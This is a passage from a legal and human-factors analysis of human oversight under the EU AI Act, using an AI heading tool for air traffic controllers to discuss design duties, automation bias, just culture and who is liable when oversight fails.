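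During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament proposed moving medical devices into the group with cars and aircraft, but the final text left them where they were. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, points out that the AI Act's requirements therefore still apply directly instead of being transferred into device law. The Commission can limit requirements that device law already matches, but this power is unlikely to affect Article 14 much because device law contains so little on human oversight. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

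## From human-centred design to human oversight

Overseers must understand a system, notice its faults and take over in time. This is a demanding job, and for many people it differs from the one they trained for. Critics of the AI Act believe it promotes this change without ensuring that anyone designs the new job well.

### What "human-centred" means

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), formally defines human-centred design as an approach that "aims to make interactive systems more usable". Designers focus on how people will use the system and apply research on human factors, meaning how people interact with the other parts of a system. A system is usable to the extent that particular users can achieve particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context.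 For the heading tool, the users are licensed controllers, the goal is to keep aircraft apart, and the context might be a busy sector at night.

The standard has six principles. A design team should start from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings. It should involve users throughout, evaluate designs with them, and repeat these steps until the design works. It should also consider the whole experience of using the system, and include people with different kinds of expertise. Repetition matters because many needs emerge only once users have seen a possible solution. When an organisation orders a custom-made system, the staff who will work with it can take part directly. This is often possible for an air traffic service, but usually not for a small hospital that buys finished software.

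Companies follow the standard voluntarily, and ISO confirmed in 2025 that it remains current. It covers process control systems as well as websites and vending machines, but it doesn't deal with safety in detail.

Aviation policy papers use the phrase more loosely. Franchina (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, names four that share a "human-centred approach", among them a working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European master plan for air traffic management. The idea is that people remain central to the operation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) calls "people create safety" a core tenet of aviation.

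A company could satisfy one meaning and not the other. It could follow every step of the ISO standard and still build a tool that does most of the controllers' work, because the standard doesn't specify who does what. It could also leave controllers in charge of everything but give them badly designed screens.

The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI", according to the Omnibus recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Act's own recitals explain that AI should be a tool for people and increase their well-being. This principle describes whom the technology should serve, but a provider can't use it to work out the layout of a controller's display.

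### Franchina's claim

Federico Franchina is a professor of transport law and a former legal expert at EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. In 2023 he wrote in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine that the proposed Act "seems to shift from a human-centred approach to a human oversight approach". His claim was cautious, and it concerned a draft. He quoted Parliament's version of the oversight duties, which included an exception for harmful human interference that was later dropped.

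Franchina supports it only briefly before he turns to liability. Existing rules, he says, rest on the understanding that people carry out operations, and international and EU rules on air traffic services already consider the controller's perspective. With the missing steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Existing aviation rules assume that people perform the operation.
2. The AI Act assumes that the system performs it and a person watches.
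3. Watching is a different job from doing, and people do it worse.
4. The Act therefore changes the human role without designing for it.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion. A law could give people a harder job and also require a design that makes it manageable, so a critic has to show that the Act does not require such a design.

Franchina is broadly right about existing rules, at least for air traffic control, where a licensed person issues the instructions. One exception is when two airliners come dangerously close. The pilots must then normally follow an onboard system's instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them to do something else, so they are carrying out a decision made by a machine.

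The claim about what the AI Act assumes is weaker. Article 14 does not state that the system performs the task. Its point on automation bias gives special attention to systems that only advise people, and the draft that Franchina quoted already contained that passage. The claim is stronger as a prediction. Because the Act accepts an overseer on the loop, a company may automate the work and keep one person to watch it. After the Act became law, the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA) was still asking, in *The future of Air Traffic Management*, what role people are to have.

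### Four changes in one word

A shift towards oversight could mean that someone else performs the task, that people adapt to the system rather than the system to them, that designers pursue a different goal, or that a different person is accountable for the result. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

*Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) describes the division of work between a person and an automated system on a scale with seven positions. Near one end, the person uses the system as a tool. Further along, the person supervises the system as an assistant, then the two become partners, and then the roles reverse, with the person assisting the system. Control, authority and responsibility shift from the person to the system along the scale. This possible reversal was already a concern in 1985, when Chambers and Nagel, quoted in the paper, asked whether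 the automated system should assist the pilot "or vice versa".

They also describe an experimental system that looks for debris on runways, which shows why it matters how work is divided between people and the system. It found 1,566 objects, missed 215 and reported 134 that weren't there. If an airport used this system to inspect the runway and had an employee check its reports, the employee could dismiss the 134 false reports by looking at each reported location. But no report would point to the 215 missed objects, about 12% of the real ones. To find those, the employee would still have to inspect the runway, which is the task the airport had meant to automate.

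Human-centred designers fit the system to its users, but an employer that needs overseers has to select and train staff to fit the system. *The role of workforce planning in the implementation of Human-AI Teaming* lists AI oversight among the skills that transport employers should build into recruitment, training and careers. Training can be part of human-centred design, since ISO counts it as part of an interactive system where appropriate, but using it in place of a better design departs from that approach. If controllers keep misreading the tool's display, the provider can redesign the display or the air traffic service can run a course on it. The course will often be cheaper for the provider, because the air traffic service pays for it.

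The goal of design may also differ. Under ISO, it is to help users achieve their goals, while under Article 14 it is to enable a person to oversee the system so that it does less harm. A heading tool that required controllers to give a written reason for every heading they accepted might make them more careful, but it would be exhausting to use. One that resolved all conflicts without telling them would be pleasant to use but very hard to oversee.

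In the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people. The Act therefore treats people as a protection against the system's errors in Article 14 and as a source of errors in Article 15. Both views are reasonable, but neither article treats the overseer as someone with a job of their own to do, which is the starting point of human-centred design.

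People can keep the same responsibility even when the rest of their role changes. An air traffic controller, for example, might remain answerable for aircraft separation after the tool has started choosing the headings. This seems to trouble Franchina most, and he calls it unfair to place all responsibility on people and their duty to oversee.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the claim that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it. It examines what happens to operators when engineers automate a process. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with examples from flight decks. Strauch (2017), in a tribute that borrows her title, explains that after the Three Mile Island accident, managers, designers and regulators called for removing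 operators from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that this could make the problems worse.

Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to automate the operator's work. But designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them. They usually include monitoring the automatic system and either taking over or calling someone more experienced when it fails.

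Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. It then becomes hard to tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or because of the operator's own corrections. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so an operator whose skill has faded needs more of it than usual.

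Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge, and people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators also need a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, they might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation doesn't get that preparation.

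Having the operator only monitor the plant doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research on prolonged monitoring to argue that nobody can pay effective visual attention to a source of information for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

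Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never tires. Engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she calls "an impossible task". If a computer weighs more factors, faster and more precisely than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if human judgement wasn't good enough for the original task, it is unclear why it should be good enough to choose between the computer's answer and the operator's own.

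The job also becomes unpleasant, because it is boring and carries great responsibility but gives the operator no chance to keep up the necessary skills. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need a person to step in.

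Some of these claims are too strong. The vigilance experiments found a gradual decline, not a point after which people notice nothing, and people with no other task monitored well in the 1993 flight simulation. People can also sometimes check a system that performs better than they do. For example, a controller who couldn't work out the best of fifty headings may still see that the suggested one is safe.

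The main point still holds after these corrections. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation. Bainbridge's reasoning fits best where automation handles normal operation and a person must step in when it fails. It applies less to a tool that only offers suggestions to a controller who is still managing the traffic, and it does not show that automation makes the whole operation less safe.

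Bainbridge accepted automation, and most of her remedies are decisions about design. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in simulators if that isn't feasible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should prepare for those by learning general strategies for solving problems. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. If an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. If a failure would happen too fast for any person to respond, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the harm would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

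She also discussed using computers to support operators who stay in control, which is close to what aviation policy papers mean by a human-centred approach. She didn't expect this to be easy either. In a 1980 study she cites, computer assistance worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Testing the replies against the final text

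Article 14 of the Act imposes a design duty and names interface tools, so the Act does take design into account when it changes the human role. This doesn't show that the Act requires human-centred design, as becomes clearer when we compare the six ISO principles with the Act's requirements for providers.

| ISO principle | Closest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Understand users, tasks and surroundings | Oversight measures must fit the context of use; risk management must consider the knowledge and training that the provider can expect of the deployer |
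| Involve users throughout | None; the Act encourages participation in design only through voluntary codes of conduct |
| Evaluate designs with users | The provider must test the system, but the Act doesn't specify tests with overseers |
| Repeat the process | Risk management must be iterative and continue for the system's whole life |
| Consider the whole experience of use | None |
| Bring different expertise into the design team | No binding requirement |

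Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system, leaves the same gap. The version reproduced by Osborne Clarke calls for written procedures for designing, checking and testing the AI system, and for a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but it doesn't mention the people who will use the AI system. A provider could try to comply with Article 14 by adding a warning display and a stop button that no controller had ever tried. An authority might object that such a system can't be "effectively overseen", but the provider wouldn't have skipped any step the Act spells out.

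*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) similarly calls the Act's principles of human agency and oversight sound but "unlikely to be enough".

Another reply is that supervision is much older than AI. The operators Bainbridge described in 1983 were already supervisors, and Strauch recounts that Wiener and Curry had already linked a series of aircraft accidents in the 1970s to automation taking over pilots' tasks. The AI Act can't have started a change that was under way half a century earlier. The earlier period wasn't always human-centred either. Strauch quotes a researcher who wrote in 1967 that many people had begun to accept the idea of the human operator as a servomechanism, a device that automatically corrects errors.

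This reply is historically accurate, but it helps the Act's defenders less than they might expect. If supervision caused problems for decades before AI, legislators had decades of research to draw on when they wrote the oversight rules. The reply also fits pilots better than controllers. Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for generations, whereas most controllers still work out and issue instructions themselves. Supervising a tool that sends headings by itself would be a new kind of job for controllers, and Franchina was writing for their profession.

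Oversight can also be part of human-centred design. ISO's idea of human-centred quality includes avoiding harm from use, and a companion standard (ISO, 2019) lists freedom from risks arising from human use among the objectives. The connection is explicit in aviation, where the abstract *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* treats a design as human-centric if people can keep their safety function and an overview of the system, detect when the AI goes wrong, and step in. On this view, designers don't have to choose between the two approaches, because good human-centred design includes oversight.

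That is probably the best answer to Franchina's claim as he worded it. It also shows the limit of Article 14, because one part of human-centred design can't replace the rest. A design team that started from the controller's work might conclude that the heading tool should only highlight converging aircraft, so that the controller keeps both the skill and the picture of the traffic. Article 14 ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy but doesn't require the provider to justify that level, even though the choice of what to automate left Bainbridge's operators with a job that nobody had designed.

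### Deciding and correcting

Whether the Act turns people into watchers depends partly on what counts as oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a person in or on a loop with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first kind of contribution constitutive, because it helps make up the decision, and compare it to a gate. They call the second kind corrective and compare it to a switch.

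These roles are adjacent levels on a common scale of automation. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if a person approves it. At the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. This reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If an air traffic controller is distracted, a tool that waits for approval sends no heading to the pilot, while a tool that acts unless vetoed sends the heading whether it is good or bad. Neither default is safe, because a missing instruction may leave two aircraft on converging courses and an unchecked one may create a new conflict.

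Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who can consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that oversight implies being on the loop, where a person, as overseer, isn't needed to make the decision. If they are right, Franchina's suspicion is partly justified, because a law requiring oversight would require a person in the corrective position.

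The difficult case is the controller who must approve every suggestion and so is in the loop by the causal test. Many times in a shift, this controller also disregards or replaces a suggested heading, which is what point (d) of Article 14 describes. The two-person check in paragraph 5 is even harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because the Act requires it before anyone acts on a match and still counts it among the oversight measures. So in the Act's terms, a check required before action can be a form of oversight. This doesn't refute Baum and Laux's classification, because they say they don't set out to explain the Act's terms, but it counts against using the classification to interpret Article 14.

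They argue that one person can have two roles in such cases. The controller approves headings as part of the process and also oversees the tool from outside, for instance by noticing that it has suggested strange turns all morning and switching it off. They warn that combining the roles is risky because someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to judge it and fall into automation bias. They suggest an independent person who reviews patterns across many decisions, or an interface that shows when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

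This works when approving and overseeing are separate acts. It works less well when the controller rejects one bad heading, because that act both withholds an approval and corrects the tool. The right description depends on where the process ends. If it ends when a heading reaches the pilot, the controller is a necessary part of it. If it ends when a suggestion appears on the screen, the tool has completed it alone and the controller corrects it from outside. Baum and Laux accept that their categories depend on how one defines the process. But then redefining the process can turn almost any gate into a switch, and a designer can learn very little about what the controller should do from the rule that oversight implies being on the loop.

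More usefully, Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person's approval isn't enough for oversight. Every decision may need a controller's approval, but a controller who clicks "accept" on everything prevents nothing. They apply this to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Its wording seems to call for a person in the loop, and a company might try to comply by having someone rubber-stamp results. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

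Baum and Laux also ask whether a person's judgement is independent of the system, meaning that the person could have reached the same judgement without it. A controller who learned to separate traffic by hand usually could, but one who has used the heading tool since the first day of training may see traffic in the tool's terms and find its headings natural. Their example is an intensive care doctor whose sense of danger has been shaped by long use of a warning system, which influences even the doctor's decisions to override it. This adds to Bainbridge's worry that later generations may lack the old skills, because they may also agree with the system too easily to notice that anything is missing.

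People can also exert control before a system acts. In Baum and Laux's example, nobody can correct a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can adjust the conditions that trigger it, review the results and adjust the conditions again. For the heading tool, an air traffic service could forbid turns of more than thirty degrees near the edge of its airspace. The person who sets such limits neither performs nor monitors the task, so moving away from manual work doesn't have to lead to passive monitoring.

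### Spotting a change of role during design

A provider can look for these changes while the system is still easy to alter. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) describe a method from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, and demonstrate it on an assistant for airport towers that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Suppose one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. If the third speeds up, the gap for the take-off becomes too small, so the assistant suggests landing the third aircraft before the second takes off and shows the new order on the controller's screen.

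A human factors specialist leads the review, together with the client, at least one AI developer, and one or more users who have tried a simulation or mock-up. They go through 160 design questions on subjects such as alerts, workload and trust. If the design doesn't meet an applicable requirement, the team changes the design, and if it is too early to judge, they return to the question later. During the tower project's review, the team noted that some participants had missed the arrows that mark a new sequence.

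The team then draws a step-by-step diagram of how the person and the AI each process information and act. It asks what could go wrong with the procedures, equipment, surroundings or people in selected situations. For example, if the connection between the assistant and the screen fails, the controller won't learn that the order has changed. Unannounced flights from a flying school don't enter the sequence automatically. A controller who takes over in the middle of a change needs to understand the current order immediately, so the team recommended adding a short briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist. Each analysis typically takes one to five days plus preparation, a short time for a system that may stay in a tower for years.

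Kirwan and colleagues add that such a team can track whether users feel that the AI might affect their role and motivation. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the approach monitors "subtle shifts" in the operator's role and responsibilities as a warning that the system is becoming less human-centric. The paper doesn't report any such shift in the tower project, so this part of the method is still mostly a proposal.

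The step-by-step diagram suggests how a team could do it. The table below applies the idea to the heading tool and shows who mainly carries out each step.

| Step | Working by hand | The tool suggests | The tool sends unless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that two aircraft are converging | Controller | Tool | Tool |
| Work out a new heading | Controller | Tool | Tool |
| Decide whether to use it | Controller | Controller | Tool, unless the controller objects |
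| Instruct the pilot | Controller | Controller | Tool |
| Check that the aircraft turns as intended | Controller | Controller | Controller |

Once the tool starts making suggestions, it takes over two of the five steps, although the controller still makes every decision and most people would say the role hasn't changed. Those are the two steps that keep the controller's picture of the traffic current and give practice in solving conflicts. For each step that moves to the tool, the team could ask what the controller learned from doing it and whether the controller will need that knowledge to reject a bad heading. If so, the team has to provide the knowledge in another way or return the step to the controller.

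Such a review can miss changes that come later. The controllers who take part can compare the tool with working by hand, but their successors may never have worked without it. A diagram also shows the intended division of work, which may not last. If controllers get used to accepting each heading within a second, the tool is in effect making the decision, though the diagram will still show it as the controller's. A provider could catch this by following ISO's advice to collect feedback from users after the system enters service, and an air traffic service could look for it in its logs. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, but not to check whether the overseer's job has changed.

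## Who is responsible when oversight fails

A controller's job can change gradually while everyone still treats the controller as the person in charge. After an incident, a court or an employer has to decide who should be held responsible. Franchina describes two cases that end in an incident. In one, the controller doesn't take a correct action suggested by an AI tool, and in the other, the controller takes a wrong action the tool suggested. He raises questions about both cases but doesn't answer them.

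In either case, a civil court would normally ask whether the controller was negligent, meaning less careful than a competent controller would have been in the same position. Countries differ on the details and on when carelessness becomes a crime.

### Rejecting a correct suggestion

Suppose the heading tool suggests a turn that would have kept two aircraft six miles apart. The controller chooses another turn, and the aircraft pass three miles apart. The tool was right, but this doesn't prove that the controller was careless. In the earlier example, the controller rejected 80 wrong suggestions and 18 good ones near storms. If one of those 18 rejections leads to an incident, the controller may have worked sensibly and been unlucky. A court should look mainly at whether a competent colleague might have chosen the same heading.

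A general duty to follow the tool would defeat the purpose of oversight and be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard an output in any particular situation. Regulators can still impose such a duty for a specific system, as they have for the onboard system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. That system coordinates the two aircraft, so a pilot who ignores it may fly into the path of one who obeys. By contrast, a tool that suggests headings several minutes ahead gives the controller time to judge them.

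The suggestion could be good evidence of what the controller had been told, since the tool's log would show what appeared on the screen and when. It would be weaker evidence of what the controller should have done. Franchina asks whether the AI follows the same standard as the controller, and it may not. A tool designed to find the shortest detour could suggest a heading that a careful controller would avoid because the crew is already struggling with bad weather. If courts treated the tool's output as the benchmark, controllers would have a reason to accept headings they doubted.

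### Accepting a wrong suggestion

When an air traffic controller accepts a wrong heading from an AI tool, the controller's responsibility depends largely on whether a competent colleague would have noticed the error. Accepting a heading that pointed at another aircraft on the radar screen would be hard to defend. The controller would be less to blame if the tool had used a wrong wind reading, because the heading would have looked plausible to anyone.

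Franchina also asks whether the controller had an appropriate mental model, meaning an accurate idea of how the tool behaves. The controller's understanding depends largely on other people. If the provider knew that the tool had trouble near storms but left this out of the instructions, or the air traffic service left it out of the training, the controller had little chance to learn about it before the incident.

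Even a skilled controller will accept some wrong headings. The tool in the storm example makes 195 errors in 20,000 suggestions. A controller who handles 200 suggestions a shift and catches 80% of the errors would miss 39 of them in 100 shifts. Most of these misses would probably do no harm, because the controller can still notice later that the aircraft are converging. But if the law treated every miss as negligence, every controller would eventually be liable for it.

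Research on automation bias makes the standard of care harder to set. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A court that judges a controller by what competent colleagues actually do may excuse many such errors, while a court that expects constant alertness will hold controllers to a level few people can sustain.

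A controller who expects blame only after rejecting the AI tool's suggestions is safest accepting all of them, while one who expects blame only after accepting them is safest working without the tool. Careful judgement protects the controller from blame only if investigators look at how the controller made the decision as well as how it turned out.

### Just culture and the duty to detect

Aviation has a principle for judging individual responsibility, called just culture. Aviation law, as quoted by the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022), defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for "actions, omissions or decisions" in line with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. An aviation declaration reproduced by ERA (2022) adds that organisations should assess individual responsibility by this standard,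 not by the outcome of the event.

The legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) on reporting safety occurrences in civil aviation. According to its recitals, safety depends on learning from accidents and incidents, and reporting depends on trust between staff and the organisations that receive their reports. Just culture should encourage people to report without absolving them of their normal responsibilities.

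The protections have clear limits. The consolidated text from the European Union (2014) contains four main rules:

- Member states, the EU's aviation safety agency and organisations may not use information from occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability.
- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of information that a reporter has supplied.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the reporter or the people it mentions. Member states may extend this protection to civil and criminal cases, but don't have to.
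- Member states must not bring proceedings over unintended breaches that they learn about only through a report, but this rule leaves national criminal law intact.

The rules on employers and on proceedings don't protect wilful misconduct. They also don't protect a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The European Commission found in its review that the regulation had increased the number of reports, but that the just culture provisions were especially difficult to implement.

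An air traffic service that assigns oversight to controllers will probably write anomaly detection into their job descriptions, even though Article 14 doesn't oblige controllers to detect anomalies. Missing an anomaly then looks like a failure to do the job, even if the controller was busy with other traffic. The risk may also seem obvious to investigators who replay the recording already knowing which heading was wrong.

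The definition of just culture helps the controller somewhat here, because it refers to experience and training. A controller who has never practised spotting the tool's errors can hardly have fallen short of their training by missing one, which shifts attention to the employer. *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine HindSight, similarly describes the overall system as the main influence on performance.

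Automatic logs are a greater problem. The regulation protects information from occurrence reports, but the heading tool would record every acceptance, whether or not anyone filed a report. An employer could learn from the log that a controller had accepted a fatal heading in less than a second. That entry looks reckless on its own, but the full log might show that every controller worked at that speed because the service had doubled the traffic.

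If controllers fear that such data will count against them, they may also stop reporting odd suggestions, and the air traffic service needs those reports to learn how the tool fails. The regulation requires organisations to adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. An air traffic service could use these rules to limit how managers use the logs, but the rules wouldn't bind a criminal court.

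### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. She points out that managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that started the accident but kept the reactor running. The control room also lacked a direct reading of a critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank.

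Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling, which happens when the wings no longer produce enough lift. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning.

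The French investigators found a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and started replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash. In the first days after it, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the operator. Only the operator later faced criminal charges, although Uber also played a part in the crash.

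These cases support Elish only in part. The reactor operators cut the cooling, the pilots had more than four minutes to recover, and the operator in Tempe was looking towards her phone. All of them had physical control. Elish's argument is stronger if control includes the information, training and time a person needs to act well, because companies and designers had largely determined those. Official investigators also looked well beyond the operators. The NTSB, for example, criticised Uber's safety management.

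Elish studies cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She argues that these perceptions can influence the law, but a few famous accidents can't show how often they do.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technician's screen indicated that the machine hadn't delivered the dose when it had. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests that blame fell on the computer and the manufacturer partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

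An overseer under Article 14 who has warnings, training and a stop button is better able to prevent harm than the Therac-25 technicians were, but is also easier to blame. Elish describes a similar problem with autopilots, which meet their certification standard if they give the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under the standard, so only the pilot seems to have failed. A provider that has supplied everything on Article 14's list could likewise argue that only the overseer failed.

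### What a named overseer adds

Liability is another reason to make a particular person responsible for oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together?* that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it liable. They explain that liability serves to compensate victims and deter harmful conduct, and a machine can neither pay damages nor be deterred by them. Human oversight keeps a person or an organisation answerable for the result.

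Compensating victims is a good reason to hold a company liable but a poor reason to hold a controller liable, since no controller could pay for the loss of an airliner. Deterrence is a better reason to hold individuals liable, and accountability reduced automation bias in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But the participants only had to justify their decisions, whereas the threat of prosecution might make controllers defensive without making them more accurate.

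If nobody is assigned to watch the heading tool, each controller may assume that someone else has reported its strange turns. A supervisor named to oversee the tool can suspend it and explain the decision afterwards. The supervisor needs the authority to do this, and Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for providing it, along with training and support.

Corrêa and colleagues nonetheless describe the appointed overseer as the last and weakest link. The provider chooses many of the oversight measures without knowing the workplace, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider and deployer to design them together before first use. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a deployer's freedom to organise oversight should come with an obligation to specify and test the overseer's tasks. That would be a sensible reading of Article 26, but the text doesn't explicitly require such a test.

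Companies can also use oversight to avoid responsibility. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise vague claims that a system has a "human in the loop". They quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Naming an overseer helps only if the organisation is still accountable for what it gave that person to work with.

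### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and authorities can fine them for breaches. It doesn't make an individual overseer liable for missing a fault. Corrêa and colleagues explain that the Act also doesn't directly regulate liability for damage, but that its division of duties will affect whom people hold accountable. For example, a court might treat a hospital's failure to train its overseers as evidence of negligence.

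| | Duties on oversight under the AI Act | Main routes to liability under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system for effective oversight, disclose its limits and identify oversight measures | Product liability, contracts with customers, negligence |
| Deployer | Assign competent people with training, authority and support; monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Negligence, contracts, responsibility for mistakes that staff make at work |
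| Individual overseer | None merely as an overseer | Employment law, professional licensing, negligence, criminal law |

One person can have two of these roles. A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic system in her practice is both deployer and overseer, so she has a deployer's duties, which a doctor employed by a hospital does not. Air traffic controllers are usually employees too, and their relevant duties will come from aviation law.

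When an employee's mistake at work harms someone, that person can often claim compensation from the employer. This helps protect the employee's savings, but they may still face disciplinary action, lose a licence or stand trial.

### Product liability and the missing directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI, in products that enter the market after that date. Product liability is strict, which means that a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

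Proving a defect in an opaque system could be very difficult. According to Bauer, the directive addresses this with duties to disclose evidence and with presumptions of defect and causation that the manufacturer can rebut. One presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Suppose an AI tool gives a bad heading, and a passenger breaks an arm when one airliner swerves to avoid another. The passenger could ask the court to order the software company to disclose test results. If the company refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective.

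The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift the cost of compensation to an overseer. If a defective tool and a controller's mistake together injure a passenger, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the controller's employer.

The passenger's claim still depends on what counts as a defect. One wrong heading doesn't necessarily make a tool defective, and the company could argue that it sold the tool for use by controllers who check its suggestions. But the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, and over-reliance is foreseeable. A tool that is safe only if controllers always check its suggestions may therefore be defective, though courts have yet to decide such a case.

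The directive doesn't cover claims against the air traffic service for poor training or understaffing. Such claims depend on fault, and the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have helped claimants. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Bauer reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and plans no replacement.

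Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal left out systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that they had a human in the loop. The exclusion in the recitals was somewhat narrower and concerned damage from a person's own assessment and action when the AI had only provided information or advice. It would probably have excluded Franchina's case of the controller who accepts a wrong suggestion.

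Victims will find it easier to prove a claim against a provider, while claims against deployers remain subject to national rules on fault. Those rules could work against overseers. An air traffic controller's wrong click is easy to find in a log, but it is much harder to show that the training budget was too small and that this caused the accident. A lawyer suing the air traffic service may therefore build the case around the controller's mistake, even if the service pays the damages.

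### Franchina's sliding scale

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Emanuilov and Dheu argued in *Flying High for AI?* (2021) that trust in aviation AI would require more work on who is liable. Under the liability regime Franchina proposes, courts would keep the traditional tests of intent and causation when people supervise the AI or the AI is transparent, and adapt them when it operates autonomously or lacks transparency.

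It is reasonable to treat opaque systems differently because negligence depends heavily on what someone could foresee, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a neural network would fail with one particular pattern of traffic. A victim might then be unable to show that anyone was at fault under the traditional tests. Adapted tests could close this gap while leaving ordinary rules in place where people understand and control the system.

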